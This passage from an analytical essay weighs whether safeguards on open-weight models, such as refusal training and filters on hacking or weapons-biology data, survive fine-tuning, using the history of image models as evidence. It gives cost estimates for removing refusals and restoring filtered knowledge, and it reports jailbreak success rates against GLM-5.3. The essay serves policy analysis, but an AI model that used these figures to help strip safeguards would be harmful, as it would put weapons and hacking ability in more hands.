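Pictures for retraining SDXL were plentiful, but good technical text about dangerous biology is scarcer, and some of it is hazardous to collect. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think data may become a key bottleneck. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same people, say it is unclear whether getting the data is a real obstacle, and note that the fine-tuning itself may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

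How easily an attacker can restore filtered knowledge probably varies by subject. The viral protein data that Maiwald and colleagues filtered out was mostly public, but practical know-how that specialists rarely write down would be much harder to replace. An attacker could also ask an unfiltered language model to write the training documents, but anyone with a good enough unfiltered model has little reason to retrain a filtered one.

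O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make recovery harder by adding documents with false biology to the training data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents made the models better at guessing answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Larger models and cheaper methods

The best open-weight language models are far larger than any image model in this history. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), more than 230 times as many as Flux.1. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. Just loading them would take 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, while training a LoRA of a face takes one consumer graphics card.

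Hardware is less of an obstacle because it can be rented. In 2023, undoing the refusal training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost under $200. In a personal blog post, *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3, a leading model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, at about $1,200. If that is roughly right, the cost has risen about sixfold in three years, a small increase for a much more capable model.

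Creţu and colleagues' standard for a secure open-weight model is that modifying it should take about as much effort as training a new one. Filtered language models are nowhere near this. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attack used 305 million:

$$\frac{305 \text{ million}}{550 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.055\% \approx \frac{1}{1{,}800}$$

The hobbyist's retraining of SDXL took roughly 0.7% to 2% of the computing reported for an early Stable Diffusion model. By this measure, attacking the language-model filter took less than a tenth as much computing, although the hobbyist wanted a polished product and the attackers only wanted correct answers to test questions.

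### One bill, split two ways

Suppose it costs $200,000 to restore a language model's knowledge of a subject filtered from its training data. Producing the documents O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks, and the accompanying test questions, cost about that much. If N people split the cost equally, each pays $200,000/N.

| | 5,000 hobbyists | A secret group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $40 | $40,000 |
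| Average cost per person if one attempt in three succeeds | $120 | $120,000 |
| Total if ten such groups want the result | $200,000, because the first group uploads it | $2 million, because each group starts again |

The first row is less important than it looks because image projects rarely split their costs evenly. Chroma relied heavily on one anonymous donor, and a rich sponsor could likewise fund a group of five. Most lone extremists couldn't afford a $200,000 bill, but a government could.

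Secrecy matters more in the last row. A group planning an attack has good reason to keep its model private, so the next group has to do all the work itself. That protection would end if the model leaked, as NovelAI's private anime model did in 2022.

Nearly all of the $200,000 is for data and expertise, since the computing in O'Brien and colleagues' attack cost about $50. If a group of five could find suitable documents for $1,000, each member would pay about $200, and it would hardly matter that they can't split the cost with thousands of others.

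### Many small harms or one very large one

Deterring most users prevents most of the harm when each user would do a similar amount. If 1,000 people would each make ten abusive images, a safeguard that deters 900 of them prevents 9,000 of the 10,000 images.

Now suppose 1,000 people want to build a biological weapon, and only two of them have any chance of succeeding with a model's help, at 10% each. The probability of at least one success is

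$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^2 = 19\%$$

If the safeguard puts off 900 of the other 998, the probability is still 19%.

This assumes that the model is useful only to people who are already capable, but AI companies also worry about beginners. O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic, which could not rule out that one of its models would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make such weapons. Suppose the model gives each of the 998 beginners a 0.1% chance. The probability of at least one success is then about 70%, and deterring 900 of them cuts it to about 27%. Someone who needs a model's help with biology may well need help retraining a model too, so a modest obstacle could stop many of the people the model would otherwise make dangerous.

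All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate that friction helps little if the danger comes from a few experts, and helps a lot if it comes from many beginners and nobody publishes a restored model for them to download.

Hacking falls somewhere in between. There are many attackers, and most do limited damage, but one serious flaw in common software can affect millions of people. The ability to find flaws also helps the people who fix them, while the ability to make intimate images of someone without their consent has no comparable benefit.

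### Whether a comparable model is already public

A filter on an open-weight model protects people only until someone restores the missing content or releases an equally good model without the filter:

$$T_{\text{protection}} = \min(T_{\text{restored}},\; T_{\text{alternative}})$$

For Stable Diffusion 2, the second term was zero because version 1.5 was already public. SDXL was clearly better than earlier unfiltered models, so the first term mattered, and it was less than 11 months.

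Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight language model in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's gap as the time since a public closed model first reached its score on a general index. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap at release has varied but not closed. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar average of about four months. Closed developers may have had stronger unreleased models, so the full gap could be larger.

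The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in hacking. GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model at hacking and trails closed models by six to seven months, according to Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

A few months can still be useful to defenders. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months after Anthropic announced the model, its researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building working attacks. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, so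 its comparison of the two companies' safeguards needs outside confirmation. Barry's ranking supports the claim about GLM-5.3's ability.

Moonshot then took the opposite approach to Zhipu. It removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model's general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot can meet that modest goal even if every attacker uses GLM-5.3 instead. Attackers who found GLM-5.3 good enough could already use it before Moonshot released its filtered model.

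The filter may also have been applied late in training. Maier says Kimi K3.1 Pro was built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in the later stages of training. The new model could therefore retain whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking from its original training data. Kimi K3's own weights are public.

### Three readings of the record

The argument that safeguards on open weights are futile is persuasive for refusals but less so for weapons biology. Creţu and colleagues hold this view of one safeguard for image models, removing children from the training data, which they say gives open-weight models "no protection". For language models, Casper and colleagues accept much of the premise. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that it is unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to matter. Once someone uploads a model with the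 safeguard removed, anyone can use it, so a safeguard has to withstand the most capable person who wants it gone. Plenty of capable people want to remove refusals and are happy to share the result, but someone who removes a safeguard against weapons biology may not upload anything.

Kamachee and colleagues argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that imperfect safeguards create useful friction. They say safeguards deter beginners, prevent some harm that users cause by accident, and make it possible to write laws against deliberately removing them. They also argue that the first widely available models shape what users expect and what other people build. The image record supports this well, since a head start of about three months helped keep people on version 1 of Stable Diffusion for years. Casper, who co-wrote the paper, takes a similar position on friction in language models in *Open Technical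 Problems*, where the stated aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". But friction fades once someone packages a model without safeguards for beginners, as makers of uncensored language models already do.

The third reading is that the analogy fails. Its main premise comes from O'Brien and colleagues in *Deep Ignorance*, though their argument is about language models, not the comparison with images. Stable Diffusion's users wanted something common, had millions of examples of it and could work together in the open. None of that holds for someone trying to restore expert knowledge of biological weapons, so the failure of the image filter is weak evidence about the language-model filter. This reading's weakness is that the evidence for the language-model filter comes from small models and multiple-choice questions, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks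 could probably recover more than theirs did.

People can hold more than one of these views. Casper also co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, and in the 2025 talk cited uncensored language models and then sexual deepfakes as examples of the same problem. The first view fits refusal training best, the second fits moderation by model-sharing hubs, and the third fits filters on weapons biology.

### Predictions and what would refute them

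| Safeguard in a language model | What the image record supports | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Companies mostly comply, and people who intend misuse ignore them | Misuse drops after a change of licence when nothing else has changed |
| Separate filter for prompts or answers | Local users who object to it switch it off from the first day | Most users who object to it still run it after six months |
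| Refusal training | For any popular model, someone publishes a good version without refusals within a month | A popular model goes six months without one |
| Training meant to resist tampering | It fails against some kind of attack that its designers did not test | Outside testers try many kinds of attack for 10,000 steps each, and the safeguard holds in a model that is still useful |
| Filter on hacking knowledge | If the model is the best available, someone publishes a restored version within about a year | The best open-weight model goes two years without one, with no unfiltered rival |
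| Filter on weapons biology | It outlasts refusal training, but only while good replacement data is hard to get | Testers restore expert-level knowledge in a large model for under $1,000, including the cost of the data |
| Removal of uncensored models from hubs | Copies survive, but fewer people download them | Downloads of the copies soon match those of the originals |

The prediction about refusal training is the safest. People have already published thousands of uncensored models, and only the one-month limit is a guess.

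The one-year figure for hacking is much weaker because it comes from only two models, SDXL and Flux.1. Kamachee and colleagues suspect that Stability AI resumed training on sexual images with SDXL, although the company says it filtered the data. If they are right, users had less to restore in SDXL than it seemed. It is also uncertain whether a filter caused the gaps in Flux.1.

The prediction about weapons biology is the hardest to check from public evidence. If no restored model appears on a hub, the filter may still be working, or someone may have undone it in private. Researchers could distinguish between these only by running a test with realistic data and a large model, and they would have to keep both the data and the resulting model secret.

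Kimi K3.1 Pro offers an early but imperfect test of the prediction about hacking. If someone publishes a version that is better at hacking than GLM-5.3 by November 2027, a year after Moonshot released the weights, the filter will have failed as SDXL's did. If nobody does, the filter may be durable, or people may have ignored Kimi K3.1 Pro because they already had GLM-5.3, as users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 ignored version 2. Outside testers could find out which explanation is right by fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro on ordinary security texts and reporting how much training it takes to match GLM-5.3.
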